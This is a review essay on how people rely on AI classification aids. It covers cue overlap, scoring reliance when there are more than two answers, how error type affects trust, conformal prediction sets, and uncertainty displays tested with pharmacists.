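Improving an aid can make its user less accurate if the aid uses cues she already has. Suppose a doctor uses ten cues and is right 84.1% of the time alone, and an aid that uses three cues is right 70.8% of the time. If those three cues are all new to her, adding the aid's evidence to her own raises her accuracy to 87.3%. If she already has all three, her accuracy falls to 82.7%, because she counts those three twice and the other seven only once, although all ten are equally informative. A weaker aid that used only one of her cues would lower her accuracy only to 83.3%.

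A doctor who recognised the complete overlap would ignore the aid and stay at 84.1%. If she doesn't recognise it, some distrust helps, because giving the three-cue aid half weight limits the fall to 83.7%. An experimenter who saw only that she gave the aid less than full weight might try to increase her trust, which would make her decisions worse.

The model also gives a reason to expect more overlap for experts than for novices. If an AI picks up cues at random from a fixed pool, the expected overlap equals the share of the pool that the person already uses, however many cues the AI has. A specialist who uses 80% of the pool should expect 80% overlap, and a novice who uses 20% should expect 20%. Making the AI more capable doesn't change the expected overlap, but training it on cues that its users tend to overlook could lower it.

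Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both now old models. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI only about 28% of the weight they should have. GPT-4o alone would have done better than people using it. The overlap was too small to estimate well how much people accounted for it, so the data are much better evidence of underreliance than of correlation neglect.

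The model has only two categories, so it leaves out disagreements in which both sides are wrong. With more categories, the overlap in cues could differ from one pair of categories to another. A doctor and an aid might use the same cues to tell melanomas from keratoses but different ones to tell melanomas from moles. Their agreement that a lesion isn't a keratosis would then be weaker evidence than their agreement that it isn't a mole.

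### Scoring reliance when there is a third answer

To tell whether someone relied on an AI, a researcher needs to know what that person would have answered without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. In 20 of them, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer.

Reliance is easy to confuse with agreement unless a study records each person's answer before they see the AI's. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but some would have matched without the AI's advice. Campagner and colleagues therefore subtracted the first answers' agreement with the AI from the final answers' agreement, and the difference was at most 0.27. In the study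 of MRI scans, clinicians who were first wrong when the AI was right mostly kept their own answer, with an odds ratio of 6.94 for keeping it over correcting it.

Most scoring methods record only whether each of the three answers was right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The table below shows how two common methods classify them, according to Raees and Papangelis. Ten of the experiments used the traditional method, and ten used one that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Wrong answers can be the same or different, so one pattern can cover several situations. The last column shows how many each pattern covers when there are at least four categories.

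| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional method | Schemmer and colleagues | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not scored | 5 |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not scored | 2 |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance | 2 |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance | 1 |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance | 2 |
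| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance | 1 |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not scored | 1 |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not scored | 1 |

With two categories, each of the eight patterns covers exactly one situation, but with four or more, the eight patterns cover 15 situations. An incorrect reassurance and a disagreement in which both sides are wrong each start with "wrong, wrong", so the scheme can't be used to detect the difference that Kim and colleagues found.

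It can also misdescribe what people did. Suppose a lesion is a melanoma, the aid says "keratosis", and a doctor rejects this and settles on "mole". If the traditional method checked only whether her final answer was right, it would record overreliance, although she didn't follow the aid. If she had answered "melanoma" before seeing the aid's answer, Schemmer and colleagues' scheme would class her switch to "mole" as incorrect AI reliance. The aid may have shaken her confidence, but she didn't adopt its answer.

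Schemmer and colleagues turn their categories into two scores:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

The first score is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong accepted correct advice, and the second is the share in which a person who was right resisted wrong advice. These scores cover every initial disagreement when there are two categories, because one side must be right, but with five categories they leave out disagreements in which both sides are wrong. In the example with evenly spread errors, 1,000 cases would include 425 disagreements, and the doctor and the aid would both be wrong in 45 of them. A doctor who found the right answer in 30 of those 45 would be three percentage points more accurate than one who found it in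 none, but both could have the same scores.

Another common score, the switch fraction, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. Someone who moves to a third answer counts as not having switched, just like someone who ignored the advice. Campagner and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting all changes of answer separately from changes that end in agreement with the AI, although their eight patterns still assume two categories. Weight of advice divides how far a person moved by how far the advice was from her first answer. It works for numerical estimates but not for diagnoses, because there is no distance between "mole" and "keratosis".

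Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definitions for a different reason. If a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, it is natural to conclude that the person relied on it too little. But in several experiments, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as overreliance. Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own:

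γ = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer)

They then compare the person's performance with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Suppose always following the AI would give 80% accuracy, the ideal decision-maker reaches 90%, and the person reaches 78%. If the ideal decision-maker had to follow the AI as often as the person did, it would reach 86%. The person then loses four points by following the AI too often or too rarely, and eight by following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the 10 points that the ideal decision-maker gains over the better of the AI and the person alone. This gives a reliance loss of 0.4 and a discrimination loss of 0.8. This person mainly needs help telling good advice from bad, and trusting the AI more or less would do little for them.

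The ideal decision-maker also excludes third answers, because it can choose only between the person's answer and the AI's. Guo and colleagues treat its performance as the upper limit for real people, which holds if they face the same choice. In the five-category example, a perfect choice between the two answers would be right in only 940 of 1,000 cases, because both are wrong in the other 60. A doctor who looks again after a disagreement and thinks of a third diagnosis could beat that limit. Under the formula for γ, she would count as not having relied on the AI, although its disagreement made her look again.

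Researchers could avoid most of these problems by recording which wrong answer people gave, but this requires much more data. A confusion matrix for seven categories has 49 cells. Adding the doctor's first answer increases that to 343, and the values would differ from one doctor to the next. Hospitals would also have to ask doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the aid's. That takes time, and it could change the behaviour under study if doctors who have committed to an answer become less willing to give it up.

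## Whether the kind of error changes trust when accuracy is the same

Suppose two clinics use different lesion aids, each of which mislabels 10 of every 100 lesions. Doctors might still trust one aid more than the other, because their trust may also depend on the balance of misses and false alarms, how much harm the mistakes do, how easily doctors can spot them, or how often a wrong label matches the doctor's own answer.

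For a doctor, treating the aids differently could mean rating one as less trustworthy, following its labels less often, or making more wrong diagnoses with it. These don't have to occur together, as Jackson and colleagues' two-category drone simulation showed for trust and behaviour. A doctor could also follow two aids equally often and still do worse with the one whose mistakes are harder to spot.

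### Trust ratings after severe and mild mistakes

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that trust depends on more than accuracy. The 364 online participants imagined that they were military operators or social media moderators protecting teenagers. For each of 14 images, they saw an AI system's label, such as "Cruise Ship", said whether they agreed with it, and then learned the correct answer. Most participants saw one mistake, always a false positive in which the system flagged something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was severe or mild, as judged by a separate group of 117 people, and came first, last or at a random point. The remaining participants saw no mistakes. Everyone then filled in a trust questionnaire scored from 1 to 5.

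| Average trust rating | Mistake first | Mistake last | Mistake at random point | No mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe condition | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Mild condition | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

A mild mistake made no visible difference to trust. A severe one lowered it by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points, compared with the average of the two groups that saw no mistake. Those two groups differ by 0.14, which gives a rough idea of how much the averages vary by chance. The system classified 13 of 14 images correctly in every group that saw a mistake, so accuracy can't explain why severe mistakes lowered trust more than mild ones. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

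Across the three positions, trust averaged 2.92 after a severe mistake and 3.27 after a mild one, a gap of a little over half a standard deviation. Freel and colleagues report inconsistent statistics for severity. The test result implies that severity accounts for about 1% of the variation in ratings, but the stated effect size is 4%, which fits the group averages.

The paper also concludes that late, severe mistakes damage trust most in high-stakes settings, but this conclusion is less certain. Among the military operators, trust was 0.91 points lower when the last mistake was severe than when it was mild. No comparison among the moderators was statistically significant, but their trust was 0.55 points lower after a severe last mistake than after no mistake. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, so a gap of that size can easily fail to reach significance. The test of whether the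 effect of severity and timing differed between the settings gave a p-value of 0.58, so the experiment provides little evidence that it did.

Two features of the design probably made severity more influential than it would be in practice. Participants rated their trust soon after the last image, when a mistake on that image was still fresh in their minds. They may also have been told how bad the mistake was, since the paper's sample feedback screen describes an error as "a very minor misclassification". In practice, a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not learn for months that it was wrong or how much harm it did.

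The experiment used named labels and a fixed number of errors, so it is close to the question about the two clinics. But the results are trust ratings, which don't show whether participants would have followed the classifier less. They also don't cover missed threats, which Freel and colleagues deliberately left out.

### Why some misses are judged worse than others

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, compared misses with false alarms on the same images. In each of three experiments, 33 people from a university's participant pool looked at sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks. Red highlights, which Müller had placed by hand, showed where an AI system had supposedly detected people. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100. These ratings measure perceived performance rather than trust,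 and the task had only two categories, person and no person.

In the second experiment, perfect detection received an average rating of 95.1. False alarms, such as a highlighted safety vest, lowered it to 78.8, and misses lowered it to 65.3. But ratings of misses varied widely with the missed person's location.

| Position of missed person or falsely marked object | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
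| In the train's path, under 40 m away | 38.3 | too few cases |
| In the train's path, 40 to 80 m | 53.4 | too few cases |
| In the train's path, over 80 m | 56.6 | too few cases |
| Outside the path, under 40 m | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Outside the path, 40 to 80 m | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Outside the path, over 80 m | 80.1 | 81.8 |

Participants rated misses and false alarms about equally when the errors were outside the train's path and more than 40 metres away. Much of the average gap of 13.5 points between the two kinds of error therefore came from the danger to the missed people, because almost none of the false alarms were in the train's path. Counting misses and false alarms separately would capture that gap but not the 42-point spread among the misses.

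Visibility could explain part of that spread, since nearby people are easier to see and missing them is harder to excuse. But among people under 40 metres away, a miss in the train's path still scored 30 points lower than one outside it. In the first experiment, which tested visibility more directly, participants gave the AI 66.2 for missing people who were relatively hard to see and 53.9 for missing people in plain sight, a much smaller difference than the one due to position. The comparison is imperfect because Müller used existing footage, in which the scenes differed in more than where people stood.

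How long a mistake lasted affected ratings less. Participants rated the AI higher when it erred in only two of the ten images, but their ratings did not differ significantly whether it erred in three or all ten. A second mistake also lowered ratings less than the same mistake on its own. In the third experiment, adding a false alarm to a miss lowered the average rating by 6.4 points, from 71.5 to 65.1, whereas a false alarm alone had lowered it by 16.3 points in the second experiment. The two experiments had different participants, but if the pattern is real, a formula that adds up the effect of each error would overestimate how harshly people judge a system that makes several.

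An instruction video had told participants that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it couldn't assess risk, so Müller treats the effect of position as a mismatch between what the system could do and what people expected of it. The participants' ratings can also be defended, since someone auditing a train has good reason to care more about a missed person on the tracks than one on a distant platform. But a single rating mixes how well the detector finds people with how dangerous the scene is, so a detector tested in quieter stations could get better ratings without being any better at finding people.

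The size of the effect also depended on how Müller asked for the ratings. When participants rated each sequence as a whole, they rated misses 13.5 points below false alarms. When they rated each image and Müller averaged the results, the gap was 8.2 points. Studies that measure trust once, at the end, may therefore find a larger effect of error type than studies that measure it after every output.

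### Whether people follow the system less

The evidence is more mixed on whether the kind of error changes how often people follow a system. Harris and colleagues found that the kind of error made no significant difference to people's willingness to rely on a classifier, and Anthis and colleagues found the same for the bids in their experiment.

*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) reports a larger experiment that measured the behaviour of 611 online participants. They used sunshine, temperature and wind to forecast how much water two fictional crops would need, so the task had no categories. One crop was easy to forecast because participants were told that its water needs depended mainly on wind. For the other, they had to work out the rule from examples. After each forecast, they chose whether to keep their own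 or use the AI's, which they could not see. More accurate forecasts earned more money.

The best possible AI knew the rule for each crop and was wrong only because of random variation in the crops' needs. For some participants, this variation was small and steady, anywhere from −5 to +5 units. For others, it was zero 80% of the time and otherwise anywhere from −27 to +27. The average size of the AI's error should therefore be nearly the same:

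steady errors: 5/2 = 2.5 units

rare, large errors: 0.2 × 27/2 = 2.7 units

For the easy crop, participants used the AI's forecast 46% of the time when its errors were steady and 52% of the time when they were rare and large. For the hard crop, Erlei and colleagues report moderate evidence that participants instead used the AI more when its errors were steady. They suggest that steady variation makes perfect forecasts extremely rare, which lowers people's confidence in their own forecasts and makes them more willing to hand over the task.

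If that is right, the result reflects how people see themselves as much as how they see the AI, because the random variation disrupted both their forecasts and the AI's. The AI's accuracy also differed slightly between conditions in the ten practice rounds that participants learned from. Its average error for the hard crop was 2.6 units in the steady condition and 3.6 in the other, so participants may have used it less in the second condition because it looked less accurate. But that can't explain the result for the easy crop, where participants used the AI more when its errors were rare and large, even though it also did worse in the practice rounds in that condition.

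The experiment also found that errors on the hard crop made participants use the AI less on the easy one, which matters more for classifiers with several categories. Some participants had an AI that was as good as possible on the easy crop but was off by about 17 units on the hard one. They used its forecasts for the easy crop 35% of the time with steady variation and 41% with rare, large variation. Both figures are 11 points lower than when the AI was good at both crops, although its forecasts for the easy crop were just as accurate. Errors on the easy crop, however, could make participants use the AI more on the hard one.

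A similar effect in a lesion aid could make a doctor doubt "keratosis", even if that label is always right, because she has seen many mistakes with "mole". Her doubt might be reasonable, since both labels come from the same program and she may have seen too few keratoses to know how well it handles them. In the forecasting experiment, though, participants saw the AI's record for each crop separately, and the poor record still seemed to affect how they used the good forecasts.

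### Whether people end up with the right answer

The kind of error can also affect final accuracy if people catch some errors more often than others. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a simple search task. Online participants looked at cloudy images containing ten letter-like shapes and said whether one was a perfect T. The others were Ls, which looked like Ts with an off-centre crossbar. A simulated AI drew a box around any T it detected. Participants received no feedback and no bonus for accuracy.

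The experiment on error types had 587 participants and used an AI that was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of images. Some groups saw an AI that made only false alarms (it drew a box around an L in an image with no T), and others saw one that made only misses (it drew no box in an image with a T).

| AI's accuracy | False alarms caught | Misses caught | Final accuracy, false alarms only | Final accuracy, misses only |
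|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 48% | 91% | 83% |
| 80% | 74% | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| 90% | 64% | 37% | 93% | 92% |

A person's final accuracy depends on the AI's accuracy, a, as follows:

final accuracy = a × (share right when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (share right when the AI is wrong)

The figures imply that when the 70% accurate AI was right, participants were also right about 97% of the time if its errors were false alarms and 98% if they were misses. Nearly all of the 8-point gap in final accuracy therefore came from the images that the AI got wrong. With the 90% accurate AI, participants still let through an average of between seven and eight of its 12 misses, compared with about four of its 12 false alarms. Final accuracy differed by only one point because the AI made only 12 errors in 120 images, but even a small difference can matter if the uncaught errors are serious.

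False alarms were easier to catch than misses, partly because of the images themselves. In a separate experiment without AI help, 37 participants found about 74% of the Ts and were right on 80% of all images. Since 60% of the images contained a T, they must have been right on roughly 90% of the images without one, about 15 points better than on images with one. That is about half the gap of 27 to 31 points between false alarms and misses. The rest may reflect how people used the AI. A false alarm comes with a box that shows them where to look, but after a miss they have to search an image that the lack of a box implies is empty.

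Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Most caught all or nearly all of the false alarms, but some seem to have accepted the boxes without looking closely. With the 90% accurate AI, 11 participants in the false-alarm group, or about a third, got all or most of the false-alarm images wrong. The average of 64% of false alarms caught therefore doesn't describe a typical overseer.

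Matzen and colleagues included a third kind of error that comes closer to a wrong-category error. The AI put a box around an L when the T was elsewhere in the image. A participant who accepted the box without checking would answer "present" and be right by accident. A more careful participant might see that the box was wrong, fail to find the T and answer "absent", which counted as an error. Participants whose AI made only this kind of error reached a final accuracy of 87% to 94%, but we can't tell from the task how many of them found the T. Asking them to click on it would have made it easier to tell the careful participants from the careless ones.

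Matzen and colleagues also suggest that easily noticed errors can keep people alert to others. When two-thirds of the 90% accurate AI's errors were false alarms, participants caught 89% of the false alarms and 44% of the misses. When one-third were false alarms, participants caught 50% of the false alarms and 26% of the misses. But the difference for misses wasn't significant, and results from other groups don't fit the explanation. When all of a 90% accurate AI's errors were false alarms, participants caught only 64% of them. With the 70% accurate AI, a larger share of false alarms didn't help people catch errors.

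Two further experiments, with 603 participants between them, tested whether instructions could help. Telling people to look out for AI errors in general, instead of only asking them to classify every image correctly, raised the average share of false alarms they caught from 43% to 59%, and of misses from 26% to 37%. Warning them specifically about misses didn't significantly improve how well they detected misses. Telling them that images without a T mattered most did help, apparently because they searched more carefully when there was no box. So people who know which kind of error to expect may still need to be told what to do about it.

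The experiments by Matzen and colleagues show that different kinds of error can affect people's answers differently even when the AI's accuracy is the same. The researchers didn't measure trust, and they caution against inferring it from how often participants went along with the AI, because participants had little to lose.

### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these four studies measured how often people followed each label when multi-class classifiers had the same accuracy but different confusion matrices.

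| Study | Possible answers | Was accuracy held fixed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freel and colleagues | several labels, but participants only agreed or disagreed | yes, one mistake in 14 images | trust ratings |
| Müller | person or no person | roughly; misses and false alarms affected the same images, but some misses involved several people | ratings of performance |
| Erlei and colleagues | numbers | roughly, when comparing steady with rare errors | use of the AI's forecasts |
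| Matzen and colleagues | T present or absent | yes, at 70%, 80% and 90% | final accuracy |

In a better test, participants could first learn to sort images into three unfamiliar categories, A, B and C, until they are right about 70% of the time. Each participant would then classify 150 images, 50 from each category, with help from a simulated aid that is right on 120 of them. The aid's 30 errors would follow a different pattern for each of three groups of participants.

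| Group | Aid's errors | "A" labels that are right | "B" labels that are right | "C" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5 of each of the six possible confusions | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Two-way | 15 As labelled B and 15 Bs labelled A | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| One-way | 30 As labelled B | 100% | 62.5% | 100% |

The aid is 80% accurate in every group, but people shouldn't treat its labels the same way. Suppose a participant thinks an image is an A and the aid says "B". Assume that her own errors are spread evenly over the two wrong answers and that, within each category, they are unrelated to the aid's. In the one-way group, the aid labels 80 images "B", of which 30 are As and 50 are Bs. She would call 70% of those As and 15% of those Bs an A:

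true As: 30 × 0.70 = 21

true Bs: 50 × 0.15 = 7.5

She is therefore right in 21 of 28.5 such disagreements, or 74%, and should keep her answer. In the two-way group, she would be right 67% of the time. In the even group, she would be right only 34% of the time and the aid 59%, so she should switch to the aid's answer.

Researchers would record each participant's first and final answers and the aid's label, then calculate how often people switched to each label after first disagreeing with it. If people respond only to overall accuracy, these rates should be similar in all three groups. If they learn which labels to doubt, people in the one-way group should usually follow "C" but often reject "B". If mistakes with one label make people doubt the others, as Erlei and colleagues' results suggest, people in that group should also resist "C", although it is never wrong.

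Participants would need feedback after each image, because without it they would have little chance of learning the pattern of errors. The aid's errors would have to fall on equally difficult images in every group, which researchers could check with a fourth group that works without the aid. Researchers should ask about trust at several points. The last few labels before each rating should be correct in every group, since Freel and colleagues found that trust was lowest when a severe mistake came last.

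Measuring the effect of harm would need a separate comparison. Researchers could keep the confusion matrix the same and change only how much money participants lose when they mistake an A for a B. They could then compare any change in how often participants followed the classifier's "B" answers with the change that the losses justify.

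## Whether to show one category, several or probabilities

In most of the experiments so far, the aid gave a single answer. But most classifiers compute a probability for every category, and the designer decides how much of this to show. That decision affects which errors a user can see. Suppose an aid gives a melanoma a 60% chance of being a mole, a 30% chance of being a melanoma and a 10% chance of being a keratosis.

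| Display | What the doctor sees | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | mole | the label is wrong and there is no alternative |
| Ranked list | 1. mole, 2. melanoma, 3. keratosis | the truth is in second place |
| Prediction set | mole or melanoma | the truth is there, but so is a wrong answer |
| Probabilities | mole 60%, melanoma 30%, keratosis 10% | the numbers may be off, for instance if half of such lesions are melanomas |

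A single label is either right or wrong. A prediction set lists possible categories without choosing between them. It is wrong if it leaves out the correct category, and it can also be so long that it rules out almost nothing.

The display also affects whether the doctor sees the output as agreeing with her own answer. If she mistakes a melanoma for a mole, the label "mole" wrongly reassures her. The set "mole or melanoma" includes the right answer, but it also includes her mistake, so she may read it as agreement. A longer set is more likely to contain both.

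### How conformal prediction builds a set

The simplest way to build a set is to list the classifier's three likeliest categories every time. Because the list never changes length, it doesn't show when the classifier is unsure. Conformal prediction produces short sets for clear cases and longer ones for unclear cases. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard method:

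1. Score past cases. Take n lesions with known diagnoses and give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the aid gave to the true category. A high score means the aid thought the truth unlikely.
2. Take a cutoff. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. Keep every category that passes. For a new lesion, calculate 1 minus the probability of each category, and list those that don't exceed the cutoff.

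With 99 past lesions and an error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score (100 × 0.9 = 90). If that score is 0.85, the aid lists every category with a probability of at least 15%.

| Mole | Melanoma | Keratosis | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 4% | mole |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | mole, melanoma |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | mole, melanoma, keratosis |

The method guarantees that at least 90% of sets will include the true category. If the new lesion comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score for its true category is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores (ignoring ties). If it ranks in the first 90, it passes the cutoff and the set includes the true category. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or its probabilities are wrong, although a poor classifier produces longer sets.

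### What a 90% guarantee doesn't promise

The guarantee is an average over all lesions and need not hold for each category. The hypothetical clinic described earlier sees 700 moles, 200 keratoses and 100 melanomas, so 900 of its 1,000 sets must include the correct category. The aid could achieve this by including the correct category for every mole and keratosis but for no melanomas. A less extreme aid could include it for 97% of moles, 88% of keratoses and 45% of melanomas, which also adds up to 900.

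Designers can fix this by calculating a separate cutoff for each category from past cases of that category. The counting argument then applies to melanomas alone. This method often produces longer sets, and it needs more data. A 90% guarantee for melanomas requires at least 9 past melanomas, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99.

The guarantee doesn't apply separately to short and long sets either. Suppose the aid lists all three categories for 20% of lesions and one category for the rest. The long sets always include the correct category, so the single labels need to be right only 87.5% of the time to bring the average to 90%. A doctor who took "90%" as the chance that a single label was right would be too confident. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may also fail for cases with large sets.

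The share of sets that include the correct category also varies by chance, because the cutoff depends on which past lesions the designers used. With 99 lesions, the long-run share is typically within about three percentage points of 90%. The guarantee no longer holds if the clinic buys a new camera or starts seeing different patients, because new lesions then no longer resemble the old ones. No set can include the correct category for an out-of-class input.

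Conformal prediction also doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is unless designers add that information. The first lesion in the table above has a 6% chance of being a melanoma. Given how the clinic weighs different errors, "melanoma" was the best answer for such a lesion, but the prediction set leaves it out.

It is also unclear how a doctor should use a set, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to do so is underdefined. With the 15% cutoff, "mole or melanoma" could mean an 80% chance of a mole and 16% of a melanoma, or the reverse. A doctor who sees only the set has to guess which answer the aid favours and how strongly. Seeing the probabilities would let her weigh them against her own evidence.

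### Trials of probabilities, lists and sets

In an early test with more than two categories, *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) gave clinicians an AI system's probabilities for seven skin diagnoses. Good advice improved their accuracy, and the least experienced gained most. But deliberately faulty advice misled clinicians at every level, including experts, so showing a probability for every diagnosis doesn't by itself protect people from wrong advice. Such tests were rare. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* found eight studies of multi-class classifiers for magnified skin images, and only two of them tested clinicians working with AI help.

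Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial of prediction sets with 450 online participants. Each person did one of three tasks and was given either no help, the model's three most likely categories, or a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both included the correct category about equally often, and told participants how often that was. Participants saw the correct answer after each choice. In the table, the effect size is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation across participants.

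| Task | Categories | Model's top answer right | Average set size | Effect size, sets vs lists of three | Effect size, sets vs no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in briefly shown photographs | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Types of name in sentences | 10 | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Conformal sets improved accuracy more than lists of three categories in all three tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. The advantage was greatest when the set contained a single category. In an extra experiment on emotions, sets with an average of 2.77 categories led to 56.9% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for the standard sets, but that gap could be due to chance.

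However, the trial doesn't show that sets are better than single labels, because no group saw only the model's top answer. On two of the three tasks, that answer was right more often than the participants who saw sets. For emotions, it was right 67.2% of the time and they were right 59.1%. Participants couldn't tell which answer the model ranked first, because the researchers hid the order and the probabilities. They might have done better with a ranked set.

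The trial also does not show whether people can tell when a set omits the correct answer, though Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying length of the sets may help people judge when to trust one. Participants chose an answer outside the conformal set about as often as the set was wrong, for example on 8% of trials in the emotion task, but these may not have been the same trials. If people rejected sets at random 8% of the time, they would reject a wrong one in only about one trial in 150.

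In the photograph task, people shown the model's sets also tended to do worse than people without help on objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages, batteries and blankets. A guarantee that holds only on average across categories doesn't reveal this problem. A separate guarantee for each category would have made the sets for these objects longer or more varied.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a large online experiment that did include a single-label display. On easy images, people were no more accurate with prediction sets than with single labels or fixed-length lists, and were sometimes less accurate. A possible explanation is that the top label is usually right on easy images, so extra categories mostly distract. Prediction sets had some advantage on images unlike those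 the classifier was trained on, especially when the sets were small. Together, the two experiments favour variable-length sets over fixed-length lists, but favour sets over single labels only on some hard cases.

### Confidence displays for pharmacists

A designer can also keep the single answer and add a display of how sure the system is. Three papers published in 2025 describe tests of this in which 30 pharmacists each checked whether 200 bottles contained the right pills. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* covers decisions and speed. Kim, Marshall and colleagues cover trust in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, and Tsai, Kim and colleagues cover eye movements in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*. The papers refer to one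 another for the remaining results and share an ethics number or trial registration, so they almost certainly report one small experiment on the same people and don't independently confirm one another's findings.

On each trial, a pharmacist compared a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference picture and accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an aid. For 15 of them, the aid showed only whether the pills matched in imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other 15 also saw an uncertainty plot. To make it, the aid ran its neural network 50 times with random parts switched off and plotted the 50 probabilities for the drug it had identified. A narrow green bar meant the runs agreed on a high probability, and a wide spread of colours meant they didn't.

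The classifier chose among many drugs, but pharmacists could only accept or reject the bottle, and the plot didn't show which other drugs the pills might be. The researchers lowered the aid's accuracy to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough errors. That figure seems to be the share of trials in which the aid identified the drug correctly. The aid's advice was right on 82 of the 100 trials, because in three it misidentified the pills but still rightly rejected the bottle.

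| Bottle and advice | Trials | Right without aid | Right with aid, no plot | Right with aid and plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfilled, aid rejects | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Misfilled, aid approves | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Correct, aid approves | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correct, aid rejects | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

(The unaided figures come from different bottles and don't depend on any advice.)

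The decisions paper concludes that the plot protected pharmacists from advice to approve a misfilled bottle, but the evidence is very weak. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so each group made 30 decisions, and the rates of 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 correct decisions. Kim and colleagues also report that the plots showed high confidence on these trials, so they could hardly have helped anyone spot the errors.

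On a different reading, based on signal detection theory, the plot seems to have made pharmacists more willing to reject bottles without making them much better at telling good bottles from bad ones. If "yes" means rejecting a bottle, the combined figures give a d′ of about 3.1 with the plot and 3.0 without it, and a criterion of about −0.1 with the plot and +0.2 without it. However, pharmacists with the plot accepted more of the correct bottles that the aid had wrongly rejected.

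Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how common misfilled bottles are. The decisions paper cites an error rate of 1.5%, far below the 24% in the experiment. If pharmacists caught misfilled bottles and rejected correct ones at the same rates as in the experiment, then among 10,000 bottles the plot would lead them to catch about 7 more of the 150 misfilled ones and reject about 290 more correct ones. That would be worthwhile if missing one misfilled bottle is worse than making about 43 unnecessary checks. But pharmacists would probably behave differently in a real pharmacy, partly because the aid would make far fewer errors there.

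### Why the plot raised and lowered trust

After each aided trial, pharmacists learned whether the bottle was correct and rated their trust from 0 to 100. Their final ratings were higher with the plot, but the evidence is weak because the p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.07. Average trust over the whole block was 76.9 with the plot and 70.3 without it, but the difference was not significant.

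The changes from trial to trial show more about how the plot worked.

| What the aid did | Trust without the plot | Trust with the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a correct bottle | rose | rose more |
| Approved a misfilled bottle | fell | fell more |
| Rejected a misfilled bottle | rose | fell |
| Rejected a correct bottle | fell | fell by a similar amount |

Kim and colleagues attribute the first two results to the confidence shown in the plots. When the aid approved a correct bottle, every plot showed a solid green bar, so pharmacists saw that the system was both confident and correct. When it approved a misfilled bottle, the plot also suggested high certainty. Pharmacists may have taken this as a "confident error", which makes a system look worse than an error made with low confidence.

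The drop in trust after a right rejection is stranger, because the aid had just caught an error. In 16 of the 22 cases, however, the plot was wide and multicoloured. One pharmacist said such plots made them "even less trusting of the AI tool". People may have judged the aid by how certain its output looked as well as by whether it was right. If so, showing uncertainty honestly could reduce trust in a useful system. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't vary the width of the plots independently of whether the advice was right.

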